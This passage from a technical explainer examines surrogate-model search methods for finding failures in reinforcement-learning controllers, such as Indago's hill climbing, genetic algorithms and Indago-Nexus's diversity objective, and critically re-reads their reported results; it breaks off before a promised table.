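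Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct outcome. For a configuration that failed, a failure score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

A network with four of these layers has about 4,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. Biagiola and Tonella chose a small network because each log has only about 10,000 episodes, and a large network could memorise them instead of learning a pattern that holds for new configurations. A large network would also slow down the search. They combined nine cut-offs for the early episodes, from 5% to 80% of the log, with one to four hidden layers, and trained each combination ten times.

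### Giving failures more weight

Most episodes in the log are passes, so a network can achieve a low loss by giving every configuration a low failure score. In a log of 5,099 episodes with 132 failures (2.6%, also the rate Xu and colleagues found in the Parking log), a surrogate that always predicts a pass is right 97.4% of the time but useless for testing.

Indago multiplies the loss on each example by a weight that depends on its outcome. With $N$ examples in total and $n_c$ examples of outcome $c$, the weight is

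$$w_c = \frac{N}{2\,n_c}.$$

In the example, the weights are

$$w_{\text{fail}} = \frac{5099}{2 \times 132} \approx 19.3, \qquad w_{\text{pass}} = \frac{5099}{2 \times 4967} \approx 0.51.$$

An error on a failing configuration now counts about 38 times as much as the same error on a passing one. The 132 failures have a total weight of about 2,550, the same as the 4,967 passes.

Weighting also changes what the failure score means. Suppose configurations of a certain kind fail with probability $p$ and the network gives them the score $s$. The average weighted loss is

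$$-w_{\text{fail}}\,p \log s - w_{\text{pass}}\,(1-p)\log(1-s),$$

which is smallest when

$$s = \frac{w_{\text{fail}}\,p}{w_{\text{fail}}\,p + w_{\text{pass}}\,(1-p)}.$$

A perfectly trained network would therefore give these scores:

| True probability of failure | Failure score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.28 |
| 2.6% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.97 |

A score of 0.81 means only a 10% chance of failure, so the score is not a probability of failure. The ranking is still correct, because a higher $p$ always gives a higher $s$. If a tester counts every score above 0.5 as a predicted failure, even an ideal surrogate would raise many false alarms, because it would flag everything with an above-average chance of failing.

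### How good are the predictions?

Precision is the share of flagged configurations that really fail, and recall is the share of failing configurations that the surrogate flags. Biagiola and Tonella set aside a random tenth of each log to measure both, and obtained these results for the classifiers they selected:

| Task | Early episodes dropped | Hidden layers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
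| Parking | 50% | 4 | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 10% | 1 | 62% | 48% |
| Driving | 30% | 4 | 25% | 12% |

If the held-out Parking data contained 100 failures, the classifier would flag 17 of them. It would also flag about 54 configurations on which the controller passed.

Biagiola and Tonella selected the classifier with the highest precision among those with a recall of at least 10%. They preferred precision because a false alarm wastes a simulator run, while a missed failure matters little as long as the search can find others. But a surrogate with low recall might miss a whole type of failure, and precision would not reveal this. They also seem to have chosen the classifiers on the same held-out data they used to report results, which would somewhat inflate the figures.

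Precision also depends on how common failures are in the data, which makes the Humanoid result less impressive than it looks. The held-out data excluded only the first 5% of the log, so it included many episodes from a robot that could barely stand, as the episode lengths show. Training took 1.5 million time steps over 6,965 episodes. After the first 30% of the log, only 270 episodes failed, and the roughly 4,600 that passed lasted 300 steps each, which adds up to nearly 1.4 million steps. That leaves an average of fewer than 60 steps for each earlier episode, so most of them must have ended in a fall.

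At least 24% of the held-out Humanoid configurations were therefore failures, so flagging configurations at random would have had a precision of at least 24%. The classifier's precision of 62% is at most about two and a half times as high. Most of the failures in its training data also came from this early period, because Biagiola and Tonella had dropped only the first 10%.

Good precision and recall on the log do not guarantee useful predictions. Running the highest-scoring of many random configurations found 13 failures on Parking, 5 on Driving and only one on Humanoid. The Humanoid result is no better than random testing, even though the Humanoid classifier had the best precision and recall. Biagiola and Tonella attribute this to the 47 continuous values in a Humanoid configuration, which make it hard to hit a failing configuration by random sampling. Outdated failures in the training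 data are another likely cause.

### Why a weak predictor can still help

Despite its low precision and recall, the Parking classifier raised the number of failures in 100 tests from about one to 13. Biagiola and Tonella explain that a search needs only a direction to move in, not an accurate prediction for every configuration. If one configuration has a 10% chance of failing and another has a 2% chance, a surrogate is useful as long as it scores the first higher, even if it gets both probabilities wrong.

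The tester runs each selected configuration in the simulator before counting a failure, so a false alarm wastes one run but does not add a false failure to the results. Even on Humanoid, where random sampling with the classifier found only one failure per 100 tests, some searches that changed configurations step by step found three or four with the same classifier.

The surrogate may be badly wrong about the configurations it scores highest, which are the ones a search selects. Its precision on held-out data is little guide to this error, because that data covers ordinary configurations rather than extreme ones. Uesato and colleagues point out that the controller may not be likely to fail on the highest-scoring configuration. They therefore took the highest-scoring configuration from a new random batch each time instead of searching for the single highest score.

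### Learning from near misses

Sometimes even the training log contains too few failures. Biagiola and Tonella created this situation by retraining the controllers on easier versions of the tasks, such as Parking without parked cars. After they dropped the first 30% of the log, 17 failures remained on Parking and 13 on Driving.

Indago can use a regressor, a model that predicts a continuous number instead of pass or fail. Suppose the height of the Humanoid robot's abdomen drops to 1.05 in one episode before it recovers, and never goes below 1.3 in another. Both episodes pass because the lower limit is 1, so a classifier treats them alike. A regressor can learn that the first was much closer to a fall.

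Each task needs its own measure of how close the controller came to failing. Biagiola and Tonella scale the measure so that 0 means failure and 1 means far from failure, and the search then looks for configurations with a low predicted value. They train the network to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual values, with more weight on values that are rare in the log. In a comparison using the same search method, 100 tests found these average numbers of failures:

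| Task | Near-miss measure | Failures with classifier | Failures with regressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Length of the episode | 3 | 3 |
| Humanoid | Smallest distance between the abdomen's height and its limits | 3 | 12 |
| Driving | Largest distance from the centre of the track | 3 | 10 |

(At one point the paper gives the Driving measure as the smallest distance from the centre. This is probably a slip, since a car that later leaves the road may have driven along the centre before.)

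The regressor did much better on Humanoid and Driving. It made no difference on Parking, probably because episode length is a poor measure of difficulty there, since parking can take a long time just because the car starts far from its spot. The Humanoid log still had 318 failures in this experiment, so a shortage of failures cannot be the only reason for the regressor's advantage there. Near misses seem to have been more informative about the finished controller than the recorded failures.

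The disadvantage is that someone who understands the task must define the measure. The log must also contain enough detail to calculate it, not just a list of passes and failures.

### Other types of surrogate

Engineers used surrogates for slow simulations long before they applied them to learned controllers. One traditional choice is a polynomial, such as a quadratic function of all the inputs. A quadratic is easy to fit when there are few inputs, but it has 325 coefficients for the 24 numbers of a Parking configuration and 1,176 for the 47 numbers of a Humanoid one. A quadratic also cannot represent two separate failing regions when one of them is surrounded by passes.

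A radial basis function model adds up many small bump-shaped functions, each centred on a known example, so nearby examples influence a prediction most. Kriging, also called Gaussian process regression, relies on nearby examples too, but it also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A tester can then choose between a configuration that will probably fail and one whose predicted outcome is very uncertain. Both methods depend on distances between configurations, so they share the problems with target numbers and headings described in the previous section.

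Uesato and colleagues used a similar idea for their humanoid, since its failures were so rare. Their model finds the 32 training examples nearest to a new situation and gives example $i$ a weight $w_i$ that shrinks with distance. The score is

$$f(x) = \frac{b + \sum_{i:\,c_i = 1} w_i}{2b + \sum_i w_i},$$

where $b$ is a small number that the model learns. A small network first converts each situation into 16 numbers, and the model measures distances between those. If $b = 0.1$ and the neighbours have a total weight of 4, of which 1 belongs to failures, the score is $1.1/4.2 \approx 0.26$. If every neighbour is very far away, the weights are close to zero and the score is close to $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$. Since real failures are rare, 0.5 is a high score, and the tester will tend to try such unfamiliar situations.

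Bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology have used the Parking log to compare newer types of model with Indago's perceptron. Ramai (2025), in *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of checks, such as whether spot 19 is occupied or whether the heading is above 0.4, and outputs a number. Each new tree corrects the remaining errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up all the trees' outputs. Trees suit configurations because they can handle both categories and continuous values without a distance measure.

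Montero González (2025), in *Surrogate Reloaded*, tested a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has a single value for each weight $w$, while a Bayesian one has a probability distribution $q(w)$ over possible values. Training on data $D$ minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\right).$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises distributions far from a starting assumption $p(w)$, which should make the network less likely to overfit to a handful of failures.

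Both students used each surrogate to guide the same kind of genetic search, with 50 repetitions of 50 tests. They also report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing configuration scores higher than a randomly chosen passing one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Study | Surrogate | Precision | Recall | AUC | Failures in 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramai | Perceptron | 10% | 42% | 0.69 | 15.0 |
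| Ramai | Boosted trees | 44% | 53% | 0.82 | 17.7 |
| Montero González | Perceptron | 11% | 48% | 0.70 | 15.0 |
| Montero González | Bayesian network | 19% | 31% | 0.70 | 19.1 |

Prediction quality on the log was again a poor guide to success in the search. The boosted trees had more than four times the precision of the perceptron but found only 18% more failures. The Bayesian network found 28% more failures than the perceptron, although it was no better at ranking configurations in the log, as measured by AUC.

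Montero González's preliminary tests show this even more clearly. Of the ten best Bayesian networks by validation AUC, one with a test AUC of 0.701 found 8.3 failures on average and one with 0.703 found 18.2. Eight of the ten found fewer failures than the perceptron's 15.0, although these averages came from only three searches each. Montero González then selected the best of the ten for the full comparison. Its result held up over 50 new searches, so it was not just luck, but it doesn't show how well such networks usually do.

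Ramai's comparison also favours the new model because, as the thesis acknowledges, the boosted trees were tuned much more than the perceptron. *Surrogate Reloaded* (Braszczyński, 2025) tested a convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring inputs. On the accompanying poster, Braszczyński reports that networks with similar training and validation losses found more failures than networks that merely scored well on validation metrics. All three studies are student work on a single task, so they give good reason to try alternatives to the perceptron but do not establish which type of surrogate is best.

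### The need for a training log

Although this kind of testing is black-box, it depends on the training log. Developers who train a controller in a simulator can easily save one, but an outside tester, such as a regulator or a customer, may receive the finished controller without the log. Some controllers never had a suitable log. A controller that learned to drive by imitating recordings of human drivers, for example, had no training episodes in which it passed or failed. Using near misses or Uesato and colleagues' method also requires a log that contains more than configurations and outcomes.

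A tester who has no log can create one by running the finished controller on random configurations. At the 1.4% failure rate on Parking, collecting 132 failures would take about 9,400 runs, and for Uesato and colleagues' humanoid it would take millions. A regressor could be trained on fewer runs, since it also learns from the ones that pass.

The advantage of a log made this way over the developer's is that every outcome comes from the controller under test, with no random exploration or outdated failures from weaker versions. The tester could also train a weaker controller on the same task to get failures more quickly, but it might not fail in the same ways as the original.

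## How does a search turn predictions into tests?

A surrogate scores configurations, but something else has to produce them. Because scoring is much quicker than a simulator run, a search can try thousands of configurations for each one it sends to the simulator. If $f(x)$ is the failure score of configuration $x$, the search looks for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

among the configurations that satisfy the validity rules. There are far too many to score them all, so the search has to settle for a high score. The main methods are ranking random configurations, hill climbing and genetic algorithms.

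### Ranking a random pool

Ranking, the method from the previous section, runs only the highest-scoring configurations from a large random pool. Uesato and colleagues draw a new pool for every run, while Xu and colleagues draw a single pool of 3,000 and run its top 50. A single pool needs much less scoring, but the later tests have lower scores than the first.

Uesato and colleagues also varied the size of the pool. The table shows the median number of runs before their humanoid controllers first failed. The last column is an estimate of how many failing configurations had appeared in the pools by then, given that about one random episode in 110,000 ended in a fall.

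| Pool size | Runs to the first failure | Failing configurations in the pools |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 173 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 11 | 10 |

With pools of 1,000, the surrogate missed very few failing configurations, but the search was slow because most pools contained none. With pools of 100,000, the surrogate passed over about nine failing configurations before one reached the simulator, but the search needed only 11 runs. The larger pool is usually better because scoring takes little compute. On the driving task, the search needed a median of 23, 5 and 3 runs with pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, respectively.

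Uesato and colleagues point out that if the surrogate were perfect and the tester wanted only one failure, the quickest strategy would be to keep rerunning the configuration most likely to fail. A search that is good at maximising the failure score can therefore be bad at finding different failures.

### Hill climbing

Hill climbing improves a single configuration step by step. The version in Indago works as follows:

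1. Start from one configuration and compute its failure score.
2. Make a number of changed copies, called neighbours, and score them.
3. Keep whichever has the highest score, the current configuration or one of its neighbours.
4. Return to step 2 until the time limit, then output the current configuration.

The score never falls, because the search keeps the current configuration unless a neighbour scores higher. But the search may end on a local peak, where every neighbour it tries scores lower even though configurations elsewhere score higher.

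A mutation is the change that produces a neighbour. The simplest kind alters one randomly chosen setting by a random amount. In Parking, a mutation can move the target by up to 20 spots, turn the car, shift its position by up to 1 along each axis, or add, remove and move parked cars. In Humanoid, it changes a joint value by at most 0.03. In Driving, it swaps a left curve for a right one, or changes the length of a piece or the angle of a curve. The search does not use results that break a validity rule.

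### Following the surrogate's gradient

Most random mutations do little for the score. Biagiola and Tonella therefore also tried choosing the setting to change by saliency, which measures how strongly each input affects a network's output. For input $x_i$, this is the partial derivative

$$s_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The size of $s_i$ indicates how sensitive the failure score is to that input, and its sign indicates which direction of change should raise the score. The mutation changes the most influential input in that direction.

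Consider this Parking configuration, which is the earlier example with an extra car in spot 19, beside the target:

`[20, 0.0, {3, 5, 6, 8, 13, 19}, (0.0, 0.0)]`

Suppose the derivative is 0.4 for the heading, 0.1 for the occupancy of spot 18, and close to zero for everything else. The mutation then increases the heading. If the random amount is 0.5, the result is

`[20, 0.5, {3, 5, 6, 8, 13, 19}, (0.0, 0.0)]`

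and the car now starts facing the opposite way. The gradient predicts that the score will rise by about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. However, a gradient is only reliable for small changes, and half a turn is a large one. The search therefore scores the new configuration before deciding whether to keep it.

The derivatives also depend on the inputs' units. Unless the tester rescales the inputs, the derivative for the heading is the change in score per full turn, while the derivative for the target is the change per spot. A derivative of 0.03 for the target can therefore matter as much as one of 0.4 for the heading, because a move of 15 spots could change the score by 0.45.

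This gradient comes from the surrogate, not the controller, so the test is still black-box. However, the search moves towards inputs with a higher predicted chance of failure, whether or not the controller actually fails on them. The method also needs a surrogate with a useful gradient. The output of boosted trees, for instance, changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Xu and colleagues used saliency-guided hill climbing with only two of their six surrogates.

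### Starting from past failures

A search can start from a random configuration or from a seed that failed during training. Biagiola and Tonella took their seeds from the last 70% of the training log. The finished controller may have only barely learned to handle a seed, so a well-chosen change could make it fail again. In the example above, the controller might have failed during training because of the car in spot 19, and later learned to park beside it. Turning the car around could then bring the failure back.

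Seeded hill climbing returns the seed itself if no valid neighbour scores higher. If that test fails, it repeats a failure already in the log.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm improves a whole population of configurations at once. Indago's version has these steps:

1. Fill the population with random configurations or with training failures, and score them.
2. Copy some of the highest-scoring members into the next population.
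3. Select two parents, favouring high scores, and make a copy of each.
4. With a fixed probability, exchange some settings between the two copies. This is crossover.
5. Mutate both copies, then add the best of the parents and copies to the next population.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the next population is full.
7. Reseed by replacing the lowest-scoring members with new random configurations or training failures, so that the population does not stagnate.
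8. Return to step 2 until the time limit, then output the highest-scoring member.

Crossover cuts both configurations at the same random place and swaps the parts. Suppose the parents are the mutated configuration from above and another valid one:

`[20, 0.5, {3, 5, 6, 8, 13, 19}, (0.0, 0.0)]`
`[15, 0.25, {1, 3, 9}, (-1.0, 4.5)]`

A cut after the first setting gives

`[20, 0.25, {1, 3, 9}, (-1.0, 4.5)]`
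`[15, 0.5, {3, 5, 6, 8, 13, 19}, (0.0, 0.0)]`

(Biagiola and Tonella's own example places the second car at y = 7.5, which is outside their limits of -5 and 5.)

Both results are valid, but neither has a car next to its target, so crossover has removed what probably made the first parent hard. A cut after the third setting would have kept the target, the heading and the car in spot 19 together. If the second parent's target had been spot 13, the first cut would have produced a configuration with a parked car in its target spot, and the search would have rejected the crossover.

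In Humanoid, crossover can cut only between the joint positions and the joint velocities, so it gives one robot's starting pose the other robot's starting velocities. In Driving, it can cut between any two pieces of road, and Indago tries several cuts if the resulting tracks are invalid.

### Indago's experiment

Biagiola and Tonella compared hill climbing and the genetic algorithm, each with random or failed seeds and with random or saliency-guided mutation. The baselines for these eight settings were random testing and ranking. Each method generated 100 configurations per task, and they repeated the experiment ten times. Each search had 5 seconds per configuration on Parking and Humanoid and 30 seconds on Driving.

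Parking needed one simulator run per configuration, or 10,000 in total. Humanoid and Driving needed ten runs per configuration because their simulators are not deterministic, which adds 100,000 runs for each task. The whole experiment therefore took 210,000 runs. The average numbers of failures were:

| Method | Seeds | Mutation | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
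| Ranking | – | – | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing | Random | Random | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Hill climbing | Random | Saliency | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing | Failed | Random | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Hill climbing | Failed | Saliency | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm | Random | Random | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Genetic algorithm | Random | Saliency | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm | Failed | Random | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| Genetic algorithm | Failed | Saliency | 27 | 4 | 42 |

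Failed seeds led to significantly more failures than random seeds in eight of the twelve comparisons, and random seeds never did significantly better. But on Parking, replaying the training failures unchanged found 31 failures, more than even the best search. Many of the search's changes must have made the seeds easier for the controller, although the surrogate gave the changed seeds higher scores.

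Saliency helped most when the search began from failed seeds, raising the count on every task and often more than doubling it. From random seeds it made little difference on Driving, where both averages fell slightly. Those two results are hard to reconcile with Biagiola and Tonella's description of saliency as more effective across all the tasks. Saliency may help more from failed seeds because the surrogate has learned most about the areas around recorded failures, which would make its gradient more reliable there.

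The validity rules also raised the number of failures found in Driving. When Biagiola and Tonella dropped the requirement for several curves, including a sharp one, the genetic algorithm with random seeds and random mutation found 3 failures instead of 6, and the corresponding hill climber found 1 instead of 3. Ranking found only slightly fewer, 4 instead of 5.

### What "50% more failures" means

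The paper's headline result is that Indago finds 50% more failures than ranking, averaged over all three tasks. This figure is for hill climbing with failed seeds and saliency, the setting that Biagiola and Tonella recommend. Hill climbing found 13, 3 and 11 failures, an average of 9, while ranking found 13, 1 and 5, an average of 6.3. The paper rounds 6.3 to 6, and without that rounding the increase is about 42%.

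The average doesn't show how much the results differ between tasks. Hill climbing found no more failures than ranking on Parking, two more on Humanoid and six more on Driving. The Humanoid count tripled, but two extra failures in 100 tests have little effect on the average. The seeded genetic algorithm with saliency found the most failures, averaging 24, almost four times as many as ranking, but the headline result doesn't describe that setting.

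Biagiola and Tonella suggest that ranking kept up on Parking because most of the settings are discrete and there are few validity rules, so a random pool can cover the possibilities well. They attribute ranking's poor result on Humanoid to the 47 continuous values. In Driving, many random tracks break the rules, so they expected modifying an already valid track to be more efficient.

In the headline result, hill climbing's failures were also 78% more varied in their inputs and 74% more varied in their outputs, measured by average coverage. Average entropy was more than three times as high for hill climbing as for ranking. Variety is therefore a stronger argument for hill climbing than the number of failures.

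### Number against variety

The genetic algorithm found the most failures on every task, but they were often alike. The next table gives the normalised entropy of the failures from ranking and from the two searches that used failed seeds and saliency:

| Method | Parking, input | Parking, output | Humanoid, input | Humanoid, output | Driving, input | Driving, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
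| Ranking | 0% | 23% | 13% | 0% | 55% | 38% |
| Hill climbing | 93% | 59% | 56% | 54% | 84% | 87% |
| Genetic algorithm | 2% | 29% | 25% | 44% | 98% | 13% |

On Parking, the genetic algorithm found twice as many failures as hill climbing, but nearly all its failing configurations were in one cluster. On Driving, its varied roads led to similar crashes. The coverage figures suggest that there were two clusters of crashes. If so, a split of 41 to 1 would give an entropy of 16%, and the genetic algorithm's average was even lower. A developer might examine 42 different roads and find only one weakness.

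A small example shows how a search can gain failures and lose variety. Suppose the surrogate's scores have three peaks, with heights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, and the controller really fails at these peaks with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The tester runs hill climbing from ten seeds, of which three are near the first peak, three near the second and four near the third. Each search climbs the nearest peak, and the expected number of failures is

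$$3 \times 0.3 + 3 \times 0.4 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5.3,$$

spread over three kinds of configuration. A genetic algorithm starts with seeds from all three areas in the same population, and members near the highest peak gradually replace the others. If all ten searches end there, the tester can expect eight failures, but all of the same kind.

### Why were hill climbing's failures more varied?

Biagiola and Tonella give two reasons why Indago's failures were more varied than those from ranking. First, a local search explores the area around its starting point, so searches from different seeds tend to end in different places. Second, the seeds are already varied, because they caused failures in many different versions of the controller during training.

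The second reason cannot by itself explain the difference between hill climbing and the genetic algorithm, since both used the same seeds. Hill climbing also preserves the variety of its seeds better. Using failed seeds instead of random ones significantly improved variety in 10 of 24 comparisons with hill climbing, but in only 3 of 24 with the genetic algorithm. On Parking, the unchanged training failures were about as varied as hill climbing's failures and significantly more varied than the genetic algorithm's, so the genetic algorithm seems to have lost variety that its seeds already had.

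Humanoid doesn't fit the second reason. Saliency-guided hill climbing found failures there that were at least as varied when it started from random seeds, with an output entropy of 78% compared with 54% from failed seeds, so varied training failures were evidently not necessary. But these figures come from only three or four failures per repetition, and one more failure could change them considerably.

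Driving is harder to explain, because the genetic algorithm kept the roads varied but reduced the variety of the crashes. Perhaps many roads shared one feature that the surrogate scored highly, such as a sharp bend near the start, but differed elsewhere. Biagiola and Tonella illustrate two Driving failures, one at a difficult left curve near the start and one at the last curve of a track. Because of the zero-padding described earlier, their clustering tends to separate early crashes from late ones, so the low output entropy may mean that most cars left the road after driving for a similar time.

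Bartlett and colleagues later ran the seeded, saliency-guided genetic algorithm 50 times on the same controllers. On Parking, it found a median of 14.5 failures per run, apparently in 50 tests, which is close to the original rate of 27 in 100. The median input entropy was zero, so the inputs again lacked variety. On Driving, input entropy was 62% and output entropy was 34%. The roads were again more varied than the crashes, but the gap was much smaller than in the original experiment.

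### The best search depends on the task

Xu and colleagues paired ranking, the genetic algorithm and saliency-guided hill climbing with several surrogates, starting both searches from training failures. Each method proposed 50 configurations, and the count excluded failures already in the training log. The averages for Indago's type of surrogate, the perceptron, and for their own, DreamTest, were:

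| Task | Surrogate | Ranking | Genetic algorithm | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Perceptron | 2.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Parking | DreamTest | 4.6 | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| Humanoid | Perceptron | 11.6 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| Humanoid | DreamTest | 12.7 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Driving | Perceptron | 4.2 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Driving | DreamTest | 7.7 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

No search was best on every task. Ranking did worst on Parking, where it had tied with hill climbing in Indago's experiment. It did at least as well as the other searches on Humanoid, where it had found almost nothing in that experiment. Ranking a random pool can therefore work on Humanoid despite the task's continuous values. However, Xu and colleagues' Humanoid controller failed on 6.6% of the logged configurations, so their pools probably contained many more failures than Indago's did.

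The genetic algorithm also lost its large lead on Driving, mainly because Xu and colleagues excluded exact copies of failures already in the log. When they guided it with the average score of ten DreamTest models, 36.8 of its 50 proposals failed, but 33.0 of these were such copies. Biagiola and Tonella did not exclude copies, so their 42 Driving failures may include many.

Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest identified the failing region around a seeded road so precisely that the genetic algorithm never left it, whereas noisier scores would have let the search move elsewhere. Their other results only partly support this explanation. In the same setting, two less accurate surrogates, the perceptron and a regressor, found more new failures than DreamTest (5.5 and 6.7, against 3.8). But three other less accurate surrogates found between 0.9 and 1.6, and none of these differences from DreamTest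 was statistically significant.

Hill climbing had a different problem on Driving, where it took 30 to 40 hours to produce a complete set of 50 proposals, compared with about half an hour for ranking. Many seeds were so close to the limits of the validity rules that the search repeatedly failed to build a valid neighbouring road. Biagiola and Tonella had expected the opposite, arguing that modifying valid roads would be more efficient than drawing random ones. Their searches stopped after 30 seconds, so the problem would not have shown up as a long running time. A hill climber that finds no valid neighbour in 30 seconds returns its seed unchanged, and some of Indago's 11 Driving failures may have come from unchanged seeds.

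## What changes when variety is a goal of the search?

The searches in the previous section maximise only the failure score. Any variety in their tests comes from the seeds and from separate searches ending in different places, and the genetic algorithm often lost that variety. Bartlett and colleagues therefore extended Indago to also maximise the distance between a new configuration and the tests already chosen. On Parking, the extended tool, Indago-Nexus, found fewer failures than Indago but more kinds of failure.

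### Two goals at once

The tests chosen so far form an archive, $E_{sel}$. For each candidate configuration $e$, Indago-Nexus computes

$$O_1 = f(e), \qquad O_2 = \mathrm{Div}(e, E_{sel}).$$

The first goal is the surrogate's failure score. The second is either the mean Euclidean distance to the archived tests or the distance to the nearest cluster centre after PCA, both defined earlier.

With two goals, it may be unclear which of two candidates is better. Suppose the search has these four:

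| Test | Failure score | Distance from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 5 |
| C | 0.3 | 6 |
| D | 0.7 | 4 |

One test dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. B dominates D because it has a higher failure score and is further from the archive. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A has the higher score but B is further from the archive. The Pareto front is the set of tests that no other test dominates, which here are A, B and C.

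Adding the goals together would be simpler, but the tester would have to decide before the search how much weight to give distance. If the search maximises $O_1 + w\,O_2$, it selects A when $w = 0.01$, B when $w = 0.1$ and C when $w = 1$. With a Pareto front, the tester can decide after seeing which compromises are possible.

Only one test from the front enters the archive, and Bartlett and colleagues tried two rules for choosing it. The first selects A, the test with the highest failure score. The second selects the knee point, the test with the best compromise between failure score and distance, which is B. Moving from B to A raises the failure score by only 0.1 and loses four of the five units of distance, while moving from B to C gains one unit of distance but lowers the failure score by 0.5.

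A common way to find the knee is to rescale both goals to run from 0 to 1 along the front, draw a line between the two ends, and take the test furthest beyond it. After rescaling, A lies at (1, 0), C at (0, 1) and B at about (0.83, 0.80), which is 0.45 from the line.

### How Indago-Nexus builds its test set

Indago-Nexus runs one search for each test it adds to the archive:

1. Fill a population of 50 with configurations that failed during training.
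2. Compute both goals for every member.
3. Select each parent by drawing two members at random and keeping the one with the better Pareto rank.
4. Cross the parents with probability 0.75, mutate both offspring with the help of the surrogate's gradient, and repair any that break a validity rule.
5. Once there are 50 offspring, pool them with the old population and keep the best 50.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until progress stalls or 50 generations have passed.
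7. Add one test from the Pareto front to the archive, and return to step 1.

Two existing algorithms, NSGA-II and AGE-MOEA, supply the ranking in steps 3 and 5. NSGA-II gives the first rank to the Pareto front, sets those members aside, gives the second rank to the front of the remainder, and so on. In the example, A, B and C have the first rank and D has the second. If only part of a rank fits into the next population, NSGA-II keeps the members with the widest gaps between them and their neighbours, so that the population doesn't cluster around one trade-off. AGE-MOEA uses the same ranks but chooses which members to keep using an estimate of the front's shape.

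To detect when progress has stalled, the search tracks the hypervolume, which for two goals is the area that the front dominates. Measured from the point (0, 0), the front in the example dominates an area of

$$0.3 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 4.4.$$

The three terms are the areas of the vertical strips under C, B and A. D adds nothing, because its rectangle lies entirely inside B's. If a mutation turned B into a test with a score of 0.85 at the same distance, the total area would grow to 4.6. A search ends when the hypervolume has changed by less than $5 \times 10^{-6}$ over ten generations, by which time the front has almost stopped moving.

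The archive makes successive searches differ. Every search starts from training failures and uses the same surrogate, but each newly archived test changes the second goal. How strongly this pushes the next search away from archived tests depends on how distance to the archive is calculated. The mean distance can favour a copy of an archived test over a test in an untested gap, as the earlier example on a line showed.

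Indago-Nexus completes the archive before the first simulator run, so it moves away from false alarms just as it does from real failures. In adaptive random testing, by contrast, every test in the set has already run and passed, which is evidence that the area around each test is safe.

### More kinds of failure from fewer failures

Bartlett and colleagues compared Indago-Nexus with Indago's seeded, saliency-guided genetic algorithm, running each 50 times on all three tasks. They clustered the trajectories of the failing episodes and counted a cluster as one unique failure if a run reached it. For the main comparison, they used AGE-MOEA with the mean Euclidean distance and the knee point. The medians were:

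| Task | Search | Unique failures | Input entropy | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Indago | 5 | 0% | 49% |
| Parking | Indago-Nexus | 7 | 64% | 62% |
| Humanoid | Indago | 1 | 29% | 0% |
| Humanoid | Indago-Nexus | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Driving | Indago | 3 | 62% | 34% |
| Driving | Indago-Nexus | 5.5 | 57% | 72% |

On Parking, the total number of failures fell from 14.5 to 10, while the number of unique failures rose from 5 to 7. A developer studying the Indago results would see each kind of failure about three times, compared with 1.4 times for Indago-Nexus. (When Xu and colleagues reran Indago-Nexus on Parking, it found an average of 5.7 failures that were not already in the training log.)

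The number of unique failures depends on how finely the failures are clustered. The clustering must have been much finer here than in the original Indago study, where Parking apparently had only two clusters. If ten failures fall 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 over seven clusters, their entropy is 2.72 bits. With $k$ clusters in total, a normalised entropy of 62% then requires $\log_2 k = 2.72 / 0.62 \approx 4.4$, or about 21 clusters. By this rough estimate, Indago-Nexus typically found about a third of the known kinds of Parking failure in one run, and Indago found about a quarter. With coarser clusters, the gap between them might shrink or disappear.

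The 83% increase in unique failures on Driving is statistically significant, but results varied a lot between runs. The number of unique failures had a median of 5.5 and an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the runs) of 6. Output entropy had an interquartile range of 80 percentage points, so it was about 20% or less in at least a quarter of the runs. A tester who runs Indago-Nexus once on Driving could easily get a set of very similar crashes.

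Bartlett and colleagues conclude that Indago-Nexus increased both input and output diversity on Parking and Driving. Their own results contradict this for the Driving inputs, where entropy was slightly lower than with Indago. Although the search aimed for varied roads, it made only the crashes more varied. This may be because the search spreads out all its tests, while entropy is measured only on the tests that failed.

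Indago-Nexus did not improve on Indago in the Humanoid task, where it found a median of one failure and Indago found two. A single failure has zero entropy by definition, so the entropy figures for this task are almost uninformative. Distance is also a weak measure of variety here, because random Humanoid configurations are all about equally far apart.

Adding a second goal doesn't always make the tests worse. *A Search Based Framework for Automatic Generation of Testing Environments* describes AmbieGen, a tool that generates tests for a smart thermostat, an obstacle-avoiding robot and a lane-keeping system. Its multi-goal search found tests as good as those from its single-goal genetic algorithm, and both did better than random search.

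### When the knee point helps

Bartlett and colleagues tested eight versions of Indago-Nexus, combining two algorithms, two distances and two rules for choosing from the front. They describe the knee point as consistently better for diversity than the highest failure score. The median input entropy supports this on Parking but shows the opposite on Driving:

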